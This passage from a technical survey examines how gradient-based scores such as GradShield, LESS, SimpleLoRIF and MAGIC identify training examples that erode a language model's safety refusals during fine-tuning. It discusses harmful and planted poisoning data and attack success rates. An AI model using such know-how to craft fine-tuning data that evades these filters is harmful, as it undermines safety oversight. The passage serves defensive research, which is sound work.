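The proxy also inherits the judge's mistakes, since an update that makes harmful answers look safe to Llama Guard counts as an improvement. Qi, Wang and colleagues found that their predictions matched the actual changes less closely when GPT-4o graded the answers than when Llama Guard did.

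### Grading sampled answers

It is also possible to estimate the gradient of the expected score itself, without differentiating the grade. Because ∇p equals p∇log p, the gradient of the earlier sum is

$$\nabla S=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[s(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the score-function estimator, long used in reinforcement learning under the name REINFORCE. The model writes several answers, a judge grades each one, and the estimator averages the gradients of log p, weighted by the grades. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Any judge works, including a keyword list or a closed model such as GPT-4.1.

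*NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* applies this estimator to training data because examples that lower the loss on reference answers don't always improve the measure people care about, such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests. Similarly, examples that lower the loss on refusals may not always improve safety.

This gradient estimate is noisy. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, and every token's term is weighted by the same grade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single grade for a long answer doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it. The usual remedy, described in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), is to subtract a baseline from every grade, ideally the average grade for that prompt. This reduces the noise, and it doesn't bias the result because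 ∇log p averages to zero over the model's sampled answers.

Subtracting a baseline helps little when the model is still very safe. Suppose it refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.99966. Then 100 samples have only about a 3% chance of including an unsafe answer. If all 100 are refusals, they get the same grade, and subtracting the average leaves an estimate of exactly zero. Without the subtraction, the estimate mostly reflects which wordings of the refusal were sampled. An unsafe answer appears about once in 3,000 samples, and estimating the gradient to within 10% would take roughly 100 unsafe answers, or 300,000 samples for one prompt.

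One could sample from a less safe model instead and weight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* gives the formula for this correction. But the ratio is a product over all the answer's tokens, so for long answers a few samples can dominate the average.

### Saturation

More samples would reveal a gradient that really is tiny. A model that refuses almost always will go on doing so after a small update, whether or not the update was harmful. Suppose the model refuses with probability

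$$\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where m is the margin in favour of refusing. If "I" and "Sure" were the only possible first tokens, and "I" always led to a refusal, m would be GradShield's logit difference. Let the margin start at 8, which gives the refusal probability of 0.99966 used above, and let each harmful example lower it by 0.1.

| Harmful examples | Final margin | Final refusal probability | Leave-one-out effect on the probability | Leave-one-out effect on the margin |
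|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 0.9996 | 0.000035 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.0017 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 100 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 200 | −12 | 0.000006 | 0.0000006 | 0.1 |

Although the examples are all equally harmful, the effect of removing one varies by a factor of nearly 40,000 depending on how many others are in the training set. Removing a lone example changes almost nothing because the model is still far from complying, and the same is true of removing one of 200 because the other 199 are more than enough to make it comply. The 200 leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.00013, even though the examples together take the model from almost certain refusal to almost certain compliance.

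Hu and colleagues found the same redundancy when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples and varied the harmful share. Raising that share from 10% to 90%, or from 100 to 900 examples, increased ASR only from 0.95 to 0.97.

The slow start matches the Qwen3-8B run described earlier, in which the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 over most of the move towards the unsafe copy and then dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat followed a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so on Dolly, but on Alpaca its score fell more evenly.

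Wang and colleagues relate this to the idea of a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which changes to the weights leave the model about as safe. The margin could explain how such a basin arises. With the greedy decoding used in their experiments, the answer to a prompt changes only when its margin crosses zero, so the margins could shrink steadily from the first update while the answers stay safe. If different prompts had very different starting margins, the margins would cross zero at different times and the average score would fall more evenly, which might explain the result for Llama-3.1 on Alpaca. Testing this would require tracking the margins.

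### What a margin measures

For one prompt at one set of weights, replacing the refusal probability with the margin doesn't change the ranking of examples at all. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\sigma(m)=\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\nabla m$$

so the two scores differ only by a factor that is the same for every example, about 0.0003 when m is 8. The choice matters when a score averages over several prompts or several points in training. In an average of probabilities, a prompt with a margin of 0 counts about 750 times as much as one with a margin of 8. That is the right weighting for predicting what a single small update does to the refusal rate. Over a whole fine-tuning run, however, a prompt that starts at 8 may well end up below zero, and an average of margins gives it full weight from the start.

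Effects on the margin also add across examples. For 100 harmful examples, the first-order estimates at the starting weights sum to a fall of 10 in the margin, which is exactly right in this model. The same estimates for the refusal probability sum to a fall of 0.0034, but the actual fall is 0.88. Because an example's effect on the margin doesn't depend on how many others resemble it, a filter can catch all 200 redundant examples at once.

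A real example's effect on the margin isn't constant, though. Suppose that z trains the model to begin with "Sure" and that "I" is the only alternative. The derivative of z's loss with respect to the margin is then σ(m), the refusal probability. This is nearly 1 at a margin of 8, but only about 0.12 at −2. So a margin proxy avoids saturation only if the gradients come from a model that still refuses. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by computing scores on models already trained on harmful data. The scores no longer separated harmful examples from benign ones, and filtering with them produced harmful models.

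With a margin proxy, Hu and colleagues' theorem still applies, but to the expected margin rather than to ASR, which the leave-one-out effect was meant to capture. Twenty harmful examples would lower the margin from 8 to 6, and the model would still refuse 99.75% of the time. Eighty would bring refusals down to half, yet each example would get the same high score in both cases. The score therefore ranks examples by how strongly they push the model towards compliance, but it doesn't show whether the dataset as a whole pushes the model far enough to change its answers. Finding that out requires a fine-tuning run and a safety test. GradShield does both first and computes scores only if the fine-tuned model fails.

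## Computing the score for every example

Suppose a fine-tuned model has failed its safety test, and its developer wants to know which training examples to blame. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of weights and compute the safety gradient there, averaging over one or more harmful prompts.
2. For each training example, compute the gradient of the loss at the same weights and apply the optimiser map.
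3. Take the dot product of the two gradients and keep the resulting number.
4. Sort the examples by score, with the most harmful at the top.

The safety gradient needs computing only once, so nearly all the computation is in the second step. Each example takes one forward pass and one backward pass, as it does in an epoch of training. Hu and colleagues found that scoring a dataset on an NVIDIA RTX 5000 GPU with batches of four took about as long as one training epoch, which adds about 25% to the time of a four-epoch run.

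The 25% doesn't include fine-tuning again on the filtered data. For a contaminated dataset, the original run, the scoring pass and the second run together take nearly nine epochs of computation instead of four. A dataset that passes the safety test needs no scoring, so the test is the only extra computation.

### Fitting the gradients in memory

A gradient has one entry for every trained weight, so it takes up as much memory as those weights. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a single H100 GPU to compare several ways of tracing bad behaviour to training data. The table shows the size of one example's gradient before and after LESS compresses it, and how long LESS took to run.

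| Model and trained weights | Full gradient | Compressed gradient | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 8.0 MB | 32 KB | 0.56 hours |
| Llama-2-70B, LoRA | 31.3 MB | 32 KB | 4.76 hours |
| Llama-2-7B, all weights | 25.1 GB | 32 KB | 140 hours |

With a single safety gradient, the program can score the examples without storing their gradients. It can compute each example's gradient, take the dot product with the safety gradient, and discard the example's gradient before computing the next, so it holds only two gradients at a time. Storing the examples' gradients is useful when a developer wants to compare the same examples with many targets, such as different kinds of harm, or to try new safety prompts later.

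LoRA gives the largest saving. In these experiments, it cut the number of trained weights in Llama-2-7B from 6.7 billion to about 2.1 million. LoRA adds a matrix (α/r)BA to a weight matrix W, where α is a scaling constant and r is the rank, a small number such as 8. B starts at zero and A starts with random entries, so at first A's gradient is zero and B's is (α/r)GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for W. Multiplying by Aᵀ reduces each row of G from thousands of numbers to r.

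This smaller gradient is the right one for a run that starts from the same A, because the first updates can move the model only in the directions that A allows. But the leave-one-out effect is an average over random starting values, and a different A would give somewhat different scores.

**Per-layer products.** Backpropagation on a batch normally adds the examples' gradients together, so their separate values are lost. Processing one example at a time keeps them separate but leaves much of the GPU idle. Both problems can be avoided for a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector xₜ by a weight matrix W at each token t. An example's gradient for W is the sum over its tokens of δₜxₜᵀ, where δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at token t. Hu and colleagues record xₜ and δₜ during an ordinary batched pass and compute this sum separately for each example.

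The program can even skip building the example's gradient. If Gˢ is the safety gradient for W, the layer's contribution to the score under plain gradient descent is

$$\Big\langle G^{S},\ \sum_t \delta_t x_t^{\top}\Big\rangle=\sum_t \delta_t\cdot\big(G^{S}x_t\big)$$

The right-hand side needs one extra matrix multiplication per layer, of the same size as the one in the forward pass.

**Random projection.** Multiplying every gradient by the same suitably scaled random matrix reduces the number of entries and preserves dot products on average. For two nearly unrelated gradients, projecting to k entries typically changes their cosine similarity by about 1/√k. LESS uses 8,192 entries, so the typical error is about 0.011. This is small compared with a similarity difference of 0.1 between harmful and harmless examples, but slightly larger than a difference of 0.01.

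Projecting a gradient reduces the storage it needs, but the full gradient still has to be computed first. The random matrix for projecting gradients over all the weights of Llama-2-7B would have about 55 trillion entries, so software has to generate it in pieces. This probably explains much of the 140 hours.

### Scoring a million examples

*Follow the Gradient* combines these ideas in a method called SimpleLoRIF, a simplified version of LoRIF. It projects the two vectors at each token before multiplying them, so the full gradient never exists:

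$$M=\sum_t\big(P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\delta_t\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^{\top}x_t\big)^{\top}$$

The random matrices P reduce each vector to 32 numbers, so each layer's M has 1,024 entries. The method then approximates M by a single product uvᵀ and stores only u and v, which takes 64 numbers per layer. The dot product of two compressed gradients is the sum of (u·u′)(v·v′) over all layers.

SimpleLoRIF also uses only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model. Backpropagation starts at the output, so it can stop after those four. With seven linear layers per block, SimpleLoRIF stores 1,792 numbers per example, or about 7 KB, which comes to 6.7 GB for a dataset of 939,343 examples. Storing the uncompressed gradients of the 0.6-billion-weight model used for scoring would take over two million gigabytes.

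Computing compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection of instruction data, took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about 32 examples per second on each GPU. The method grouped 43,469 unsafe responses into clusters and used these as targets instead of a single safety gradient.

The paper tested how much the shortcut reduced quality by using the gradients to predict which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. With four blocks, a problem the model later solved outranked one it didn't 68.4% of the time (an AUC of 0.684, where 0.5 is chance). With two blocks the figure fell to 65%, and six or eight blocks were little better than four. Four blocks gave a 91.5% speed-up over the basic version of the method.

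Other ways of saving time worked less well. Changing the size of the projection had little effect on speed or quality, and using a smaller scoring model reduced quality too much. Cutting examples short was fast but was rejected in the paper as unlikely to work for longer documents.

A test on maths problems can't show how much information about safety the earlier blocks contain. When Wang and colleagues ran a competing method that looks for the layer with the most influence on refusals, it selected layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, both far from the last four. The filter that *Follow the Gradient* built from the last four blocks did reduce attacks, so those blocks contain some useful signal, but comparing layers on a safety task would be more informative.

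Li and colleagues avoid weight gradients altogether. Their method, RepT, describes each example by the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the answer. For Llama-2-7B, this takes 14 KB per example, and the method ran in 0.43 hours when all the weights were trained. It was also far better than the gradient methods at finding harmful examples that the researchers had planted. But it measures how similar a training example is to a bad output, not how much safety would change if the example were removed.

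### Scoring without a backward pass

For plain gradient descent, the dot product ∇S · ∇L(θ, z) is the rate at which the loss on z changes as the weights move along the safety gradient. A program can measure that rate directly by moving the weights a little in both directions:

$$\nabla S\cdot\nabla L(\theta,z)\approx\frac{L(\theta+\epsilon\nabla S,\,z)-L(\theta-\epsilon\nabla S,\,z)}{2\epsilon}$$

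This finite-difference method needs two copies of the model, one slightly safer than the original and one slightly less safe. Running an example through both gives its score without computing or storing a gradient for that example. An example counts as harmful if the safer copy gives its answer a lower probability than the less safe copy does.

*Follow the Gradient* notes that a backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Two forward passes should therefore take about two-thirds as long as the usual forward and backward pass. The program also doesn't have to save intermediate results for backpropagation, so it needs less memory and can use larger batches.

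Choosing ε is difficult because it must be small enough that the loss changes almost linearly between the two copies, but large enough that rounding doesn't destroy the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size won't change if the intended change is less than about 0.00006. Using 32-bit numbers largely avoids this rounding problem.

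Forward-mode automatic differentiation does not need ε. It calculates each layer's usual output and the rate at which that output changes as the weights move along ∇S. At the end of the forward pass, the rate of change of the loss is the dot product, exact apart from rounding. Each linear layer needs two extra matrix multiplications, so the whole calculation takes about as much compute as three ordinary forward passes. This is no faster than the usual forward and backward pass, but it uses less memory.

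These methods can also handle an optimiser that rescales every gradient by the same fixed factors a, as in Nikdan and colleagues' simplified version of Adam. The rescaling can move to the other side of the dot product:

$$\nabla S\cdot\big(a\odot\nabla L(\theta,z)\big)=\big(a\odot\nabla S\big)\cdot\nabla L(\theta,z)$$

The program then moves the weights along a ⊙ ∇S instead of ∇S. This doesn't work if the rescaling depends on the example's own gradient. Neither method computes the length of that gradient, so neither can produce a cosine similarity. Each new safety gradient also requires another pass through the dataset, whereas stored gradients can be reused.

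### Which weights to use

Computing gradients at the initial weights takes one pass through the dataset and no training run. But the safety gradient and the examples' gradients both change as the model trains. Recomputing the safety gradient takes little compute, while recomputing the examples' gradients takes another full pass, so scoring a dataset at five checkpoints takes about as much compute as five epochs of training.

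For ASCENT, Qi and colleagues measured how quickly the safety gradient changes. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which they split into components ordered by size, using singular value decomposition. They kept the 32 largest components and calculated the cosine similarity between this part of the gradient at one point in training and the same part some updates later, averaged over the weight matrices. After 16 updates, the similarity was still at least 0.8 for every combination of four models and four tasks. It declined gradually as training continued.

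These runs used a low learning rate of 0.0000025, with a batch size of 64 and 80 updates in total. Under Adam, each update typically moves a trained weight by no more than about the learning rate, so 16 updates move it by at most about 0.00004. At GradShield's usual learning rate of 0.0001, a single update can move a weight more than twice that far, and a run has several hundred updates. The comparison is rough because the LoRA settings differ, but ASCENT's result is weak evidence that a safety gradient from the start of a GradShield run would still be accurate at the end.

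ASCENT recomputes the safety gradient every 16 updates and then takes a step along it to make the model safer. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the interval to 24 updates, the average ASR rose by 3.6 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the task. The outdated gradient may explain part of the increase, but a longer interval also means fewer corrective steps.

A ranking can remain useful after the model's weights change. GradShield's filtering failed when Hu and colleagues took the gradients from a model already trained on harmful data, but it worked when they took them from a model fine-tuned only on benign data. In the latter case, GPT-4.1 graded the harmfulness of models trained on the filtered data near 1, the safest grade, throughout the run. Whether the model still refuses harmful requests therefore seems to matter more for filtering than how far its weights have moved.

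This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that gradients from late in a fine-tuning run gave better rankings. But their checkpoints came from training on ordinary instructions, not on openly harmful answers. Wang and colleagues also fixed their safe and unsafe directions beforehand, so the choice of checkpoint affected only the examples' gradients. In GradShield, a compromised model also distorts the safety gradient.

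A developer can also save time by scoring examples with a smaller model than the one to be fine-tuned. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly's examples with Qwen3-8B and then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, ASR fell steadily from 28.9% for the riskiest subset to 2.0% for the safest. Scores transferred less well to a different model family. For Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen's scores were about as useful as Llama's own for identifying dangerous examples but much worse for identifying safe ones. The riskiest subset gave an ASR of 79.6% with Qwen's scores and 79.8% with Llama's, while the safest gave 28.0% with Qwen's and 4.7% with Llama's.

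### Which safety prompts to use

GradShield computes the safety gradient from a single harmful prompt. To check whether the choice of prompt matters, Hu and colleagues took 100 examples from each of five datasets, two benign and three harmful, and scored all 500 with each of ten prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from the other nine.

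Pooling such different datasets makes a high correlation easier to get. If the harmful datasets score higher than the benign ones on every prompt, the correlation will be high even if the order of examples within each dataset varies from prompt to prompt. Finding the few risky examples in an ordinary instruction set requires a consistent order within that set, which a separate correlation for each dataset would measure. The ten prompts also came from one benchmark of direct requests, so the result may not extend to other kinds of harm.

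Using only one prompt saves very little time. With GradShield's proxy, each prompt takes one forward and one backward pass, so ten prompts add less than 1% to the time needed to score 1,100 examples. If each prompt's score is a shared signal plus independent noise, a single prompt's score that has a correlation of 0.92 with the average of nine others would have a correlation of about 0.93 with the average over all similar prompts. Averaging ten prompts would raise that to about 0.99.

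Safety gradients that take more compute limit how many prompts can be used. In ASCENT, for example, the model writes an answer to each of the 50 prompts, and a judge model grades each answer.

### Answer length

Fine-tuning usually averages the loss over an answer's tokens, so an example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. If the token gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens. A 4-token answer would then have a gradient five times as long as a 100-token answer. Li and colleagues measured real gradients and found that the largest came from short answers. Wang and colleagues found that losses are high on the first token and the end marker, which makes the difference larger.

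If training uses the same average as the score, a short answer with a large gradient does move the weights further. The error comes when scoring and training weight tokens differently. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 4 tokens and one of 96, and the training software averages the loss over all 100 tokens. The short answer's average gradient then gets a weight of 4/100. A score that treats the two examples equally gives it a weight of 1/2, which is 12.5 times too large. Multiplying each score by the length of the answer would correct this.

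A short answer's gradient may also shrink quickly during training. Once the model has learned that answers in the dataset can be short, it predicts the end marker better, so the loss on that marker falls. A score computed from the initial weights doesn't reflect this change.

Length can badly distort a ranking. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly examples for Qwen3-8B without normalising for length, the most dangerous examples ended up in the middle. From the highest-ranked fifth to the lowest, ASR was 13.1%, 31.6%, 41.3%, 16.9% and 0.6%. Short answers weren't especially harmful in themselves. When Wang and colleagues ranked examples by length alone, the subset with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, produced an ASR of only 1.8%.

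The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, as He and colleagues do. Like cosine similarity, the result keeps the sign of the estimated leave-one-out effect but not its size.

Wang and colleagues normalise each weight matrix separately, which can change the sign of the score. Suppose a training step moves one matrix by a distance of 1 and another by 0.01, and these movements have cosine similarities of −0.2 and 0.5 with the harmful direction. If the harmful direction has length 1 in each matrix, the dot product is −0.2 + 0.005 = −0.195, which marks the example as helpful. After normalisation the score is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which marks it as harmful, because the second matrix's movement now has the same weight as the first's despite being a hundredth of the size.

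Whether normalisation improves a ranking depends on the data. Li and colleagues planted examples in a set of ordinary instructions and searched for them with TracIn, with and without rescaling every gradient to a standard size. The planted examples were harmful answers in one test (5% of the data) and false statements that replaced silver (Ag) with sodium (Na) in another (10%). The table shows what share of the 100 highest-scoring examples were planted.

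| Model | Harmful answers, raw | Harmful answers, normalised | False statements, raw | False statements, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% | 28.1% | 36.7% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6% | 42.5% | 46.3% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.9% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 23.7% |

Answer length probably explains at least part of the difference. The false statements in the paper's examples are single sentences, while many of the ordinary answers are longer. A raw dot product ranks short answers higher, so it would tend to rank the false statements highly regardless of their content. Normalisation removes that advantage. The harmful answers seem to have been longer, so the same bias lowered their ranking.

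A developer can check for this problem by comparing the lengths of high-scoring and low-scoring examples. *Follow the Gradient* made this comparison for the 11 largest parts of Tulu 3. In six of them, the top-scoring examples were at least 20% shorter than the rest. In four others, the difference was 5% or less. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the top-scoring examples were 11% longer.

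## Tests against retraining

Since nobody can calculate the published error bounds for a language model, only experiments can show how well the first-order estimate predicts the effect of removing an example. The direct test is to fine-tune with and without the example, but this takes a huge amount of compute because results vary randomly between runs, so each run must be repeated many times.

### The number of runs needed

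In the identity-shift experiment of Hu and colleagues, attack success rate (ASR) had a standard deviation of 0.116 between random seeds. Suppose that removing one example lowers the expected ASR by 0.001. A researcher who averages n runs with the example and n runs without it gets a difference with a standard error of

$$0.116\sqrt{2/n}$$

An effect of 0.001 equals two standard errors when the standard error of the measured difference is 0.0005, which takes about 108,000 runs with the example and as many without it. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would take about twice as many runs.

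Even an effect of 0.0075, the average rise in ASR per identity-shift example, would take about 1,900 runs on each side to reach two standard errors.

### Fixed seeds and random subsets

One way to reduce the noise is to give both runs the same seed and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the resulting problem single-model data attribution. They split the expected squared error of any prediction into the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome between runs. No method can predict this variation between runs from the data, but fixing all the randomness eliminates it.

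Retraining with and without the example under the same seed measures the example's effect on that particular run rather than its average effect. Averaging these single-run effects over many seeds gives the expected leave-one-out effect. The more strongly the attack success rates (ASRs) of the paired runs correlate, the fewer seeds this takes. Detecting an effect of 0.001 with 100 pairs would require a correlation of about 0.999.

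ASR is also a poor score for this test because it changes only when an answer flips. A continuous score, such as GradShield's logit difference, would reflect changes too small to flip an answer.

A retraining test can also remove many examples at once. A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, retrains the model without each subset, and measures the resulting change. The predicted change for a subset is the sum of the estimates for its members. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across subsets is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers usually average over many test questions.

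The LDS can provide evidence about single examples even though no one removes them one at a time. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the effects of removed examples add up, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual examples. This does not hold when examples are redundant, like the 50 copies of one harmful example discussed earlier.

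Tests that remove subsets still need a fixed seed. Suppose again that each identity-shift example raises ASR by 0.0075 and that the effects add. A random 1% of that dataset is 11 examples, of which about one is harmful on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95 between subsets. The choice of subset would therefore change ASR with a standard deviation of about 0.007, compared with 0.116 from the seed. Even perfect predictions of the subsets' effects would have a correlation of only 0.06 with the results of single runs. Removing half the data instead would raise this maximum correlation to 0.29, and also averaging 30 seeds for each subset would raise it to 0.86.

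### Deleting single examples from recorded runs

To compare AdamW-influence with retraining, Deng and colleagues deleted an example from one recorded update, retrained with everything else fixed, and took the change in loss as the example's true effect. Besides the two language-model tests reported earlier, they tried higher learning rates, more data and two small image classifiers, with 200 deletions for each classifier.

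The classifiers were trained on 4,992 handwritten digits for 78 updates. GPT-2 was trained for three epochs on 512 or 1,024 blocks of text, which took 48 or 96 updates. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and true effects at different learning rates. Its GPT-2 results use blocks of 256 tokens.

| Model and data | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.786 | 0.948 |
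| Convolutional network, digits | 0.090 | 0.511 | 0.791 | 0.767 |
| GPT-2, 512 blocks | – | 0.672 | 0.810 | – |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks | – | 0.327 | 0.785 | – |

For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation fell from 0.665 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.342 at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.276 at 6 × 10⁻⁶. Increasing the learning rate twelvefold therefore turned a useful estimate into a weak one. GradShield's usual rate of 10⁻⁴ is about 17 times the highest of these, but it applies to LoRA matrices, whose learning rates aren't directly comparable with those for full weights.

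Longer training also lowered the correlation, especially at high learning rates. Doubling GPT-2's data halved the correlation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ but barely changed it at 10⁻⁵. Doubling the data while halving the learning rate still lowered the correlation, from 0.672 (512 blocks at 10⁻⁴) to 0.471 (1,024 blocks at 5 × 10⁻⁵). This is surprising, because the theoretical scaling for plain gradient descent implies that the unrolled estimate should do better with smaller, more numerous steps over the same total distance. Adam's rescaling or the method's approximations might be responsible.

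For the digit classifiers, Deng and colleagues ranked the examples within each batch separately and found that the ranking improved towards the end of the run. For deletions very close to the end, it was almost perfect at 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, because few updates remained to add errors. GradShield's score lacks this advantage because it is computed from the initial weights but has to represent an example's effect wherever in the run that example appears.

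The same trade-off affected how far ahead to predict, because a longer horizon includes more of an example's effect but also more of the estimate's error. In another experiment on digits, Deng and colleagues chose each batch by the examples' predicted effects K updates later, trying K = 2, 5, 10 and 25. The best K rose as the learning rate fell, from 5 at 10⁻² to 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

In the fully connected network, nearly all the error that remained after accounting for AdamW was in the predicted weights. Converting the change in weights into a change in loss added very little. Deng and colleagues attribute the error in the weights to the first-order expansion, but their method also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton approximation, an average built from products of the examples' gradients. The measured error includes any error from this approximation, so the experiment doesn't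 isolate the effect of the expansion.

They also derive a formula for finding the examples with the largest errors without retraining. Let r be the rate at which the weights respond to deleting an example, as before. At update t, the new error in weight i is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|r_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{(H_t r_t)_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

The first term comes from changes in the Hessian between the two runs and would arise under any optimiser. The second comes from the squared gradients in Adam's denominator. Summing these errors over the later updates gives a proxy for the error in the final weights. The proxy's rank correlation with the true size of that error, across all 4,992 training examples, was 0.83 to 0.89 in both classifiers and at two learning rates.

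The proxy is less informative than it appears from those numbers. Both terms grow with the square of r, so an example with a large predicted effect will usually have a large predicted error too. A developer would also need to know whether the error is large compared with the effect, which can't be determined from a correlation between absolute errors. Deng and colleagues also did not test the proxy on a language model.

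All these correlations are for unrolled estimates of loss, not for plain dot products with a safety gradient. The paper uses TracIn, which relies on plain dot products, only to choose training data. Llama 3.2-1B had a perplexity of 2.152 after training on the half of an instruction dataset that TracIn selected. Selection by AdamW-influence from a completed run gave a better (lower) perplexity of 1.957.

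### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, estimates the effect of removing examples more accurately. Like the unrolled estimates, it expands the final score in each example's weight in the loss. MAGIC differentiates backwards through every update, including Adam's running averages, to get the exact derivative of the final score with respect to each weight. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

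MAGIC computes the exact derivative, while AdamW-influence approximates the Hessian and tracks only a small subset of the model's parameters. MAGIC's prediction is still approximate because the score may not change linearly as an example's weight goes from 1 to 0.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1% of the data with the seed fixed. For an image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on about 300,000 instruction examples with LoRA and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while two established methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size as well as in the right order, but they became less accurate as the share of data removed grew towards 20%.

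The learning rate for Gemma peaked at 0.0004, more than 60 times the highest rate in Deng and colleagues' Llama experiment. A high learning rate therefore doesn't by itself ruin a first-order estimate. The comparison is loose, since one experiment removed about 3,000 examples at a time and the other only one. But it suggests that approximations to the derivative cause part of the trouble that Deng and colleagues attribute to the Taylor expansion.

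Ilyas and Engstrom also made training smoother by adding a small constant inside the square root in Adam's denominator, so that the step doesn't change too sharply when the denominator is near zero. Without such adjustments, a small change in an example's weight can greatly alter the derivative in many standard training setups. When that happens, no method that adds up the separate effects of examples will predict the effect of removing them well.

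Each measured output requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. For hundreds of test questions, the total compute becomes large. One pass can measure any weighted sum of outputs, and Chen and colleagues try to use this to reduce the number of passes. Their method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of sums and uses them to estimate the effects on each question separately.

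Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2-style model with 92 million weights on 2,048 passages from a collection of children's stories. They retrained it on 300 random subsets at each removal rate and predicted the loss on 500 individual tokens. With 1% of the data removed, the exact method had an LDS of 0.995. SPELL scored 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.32 and 0.45 for sums chosen at random. SPELL was therefore better than random choice but still scored far below the exact method.

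With 5% of the data removed, the exact method still scored 0.996 on the language model. On an image classifier trained from scratch, the method's score fell from 0.909 with 1% removed to 0.778 with 5% removed. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, which may be why the effects of removing data are so close to additive for the language model.

The average logit difference over 100 harmful prompts is a weighted sum of outputs, so one backward pass through training would give its exact derivative for every training example. Doing the same for 500 separate predictions would need far more passes. The single pass would take several times as much compute as fine-tuning, while GradShield's dot products take about one extra epoch.

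### Finding the data behind a behaviour

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Ilyas and Engstrom measured how well a plain dot product predicts the effect of removing training examples. Other studies have tested whether plain dot products give the highest scores to the examples that taught a model some behaviour. This is easier to check than the effect of a removal, but it doesn't show how well the dot product predicts that effect.

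Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported an early, discouraging result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They mixed 20 harmful examples with different amounts of ordinary data and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA. For each harmful test answer, they checked whether the highest-scoring training example was harmful. Their baseline was a method that compares the model's internal representations.

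| Harmful share of the data | Gradient dot product | Representation similarity | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 97.5% | 25% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 8% |

With 8% harmful data, the dot product did much worse than chance. Random choice would have found a harmful example 8% of the time, so something must have pushed certain benign examples to the top for almost every test answer. The 20 highest-scoring examples were 13.4% harmful, slightly better than chance, which also points to a few benign outliers. Length bias could produce such outliers, though the paper doesn't test this. Two methods that approximate the inverse Hessian did little better, with 0.3% and 7.3%.

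The harmful examples mattered as a group in these runs. A model fine-tuned only on benign examples had an ASR of 0.48%, compared with 90.48% for the mixture. But Li and colleagues didn't remove harmful examples one at a time, and with 20 similar examples, each removal might have changed little. They also computed gradients after fine-tuning, when the model had already learned to comply, and Hu and colleagues found that GradShield's scores stop working in that situation. Finally, Li and colleagues used only harmful answers as the target, without subtracting the gradient for a refusal.

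Li and colleagues object more broadly that changes in weights don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. Benign and harmful fine-tuning both moved the weights by a distance of 0.13, but benign fine-tuning raised ASR by 0.24 percentage points and harmful fine-tuning raised it by 90.71. This is a good argument against using distance to measure harm, but not against using a dot product with a safety gradient, which depends on direction and so can distinguish two movements of equal length.

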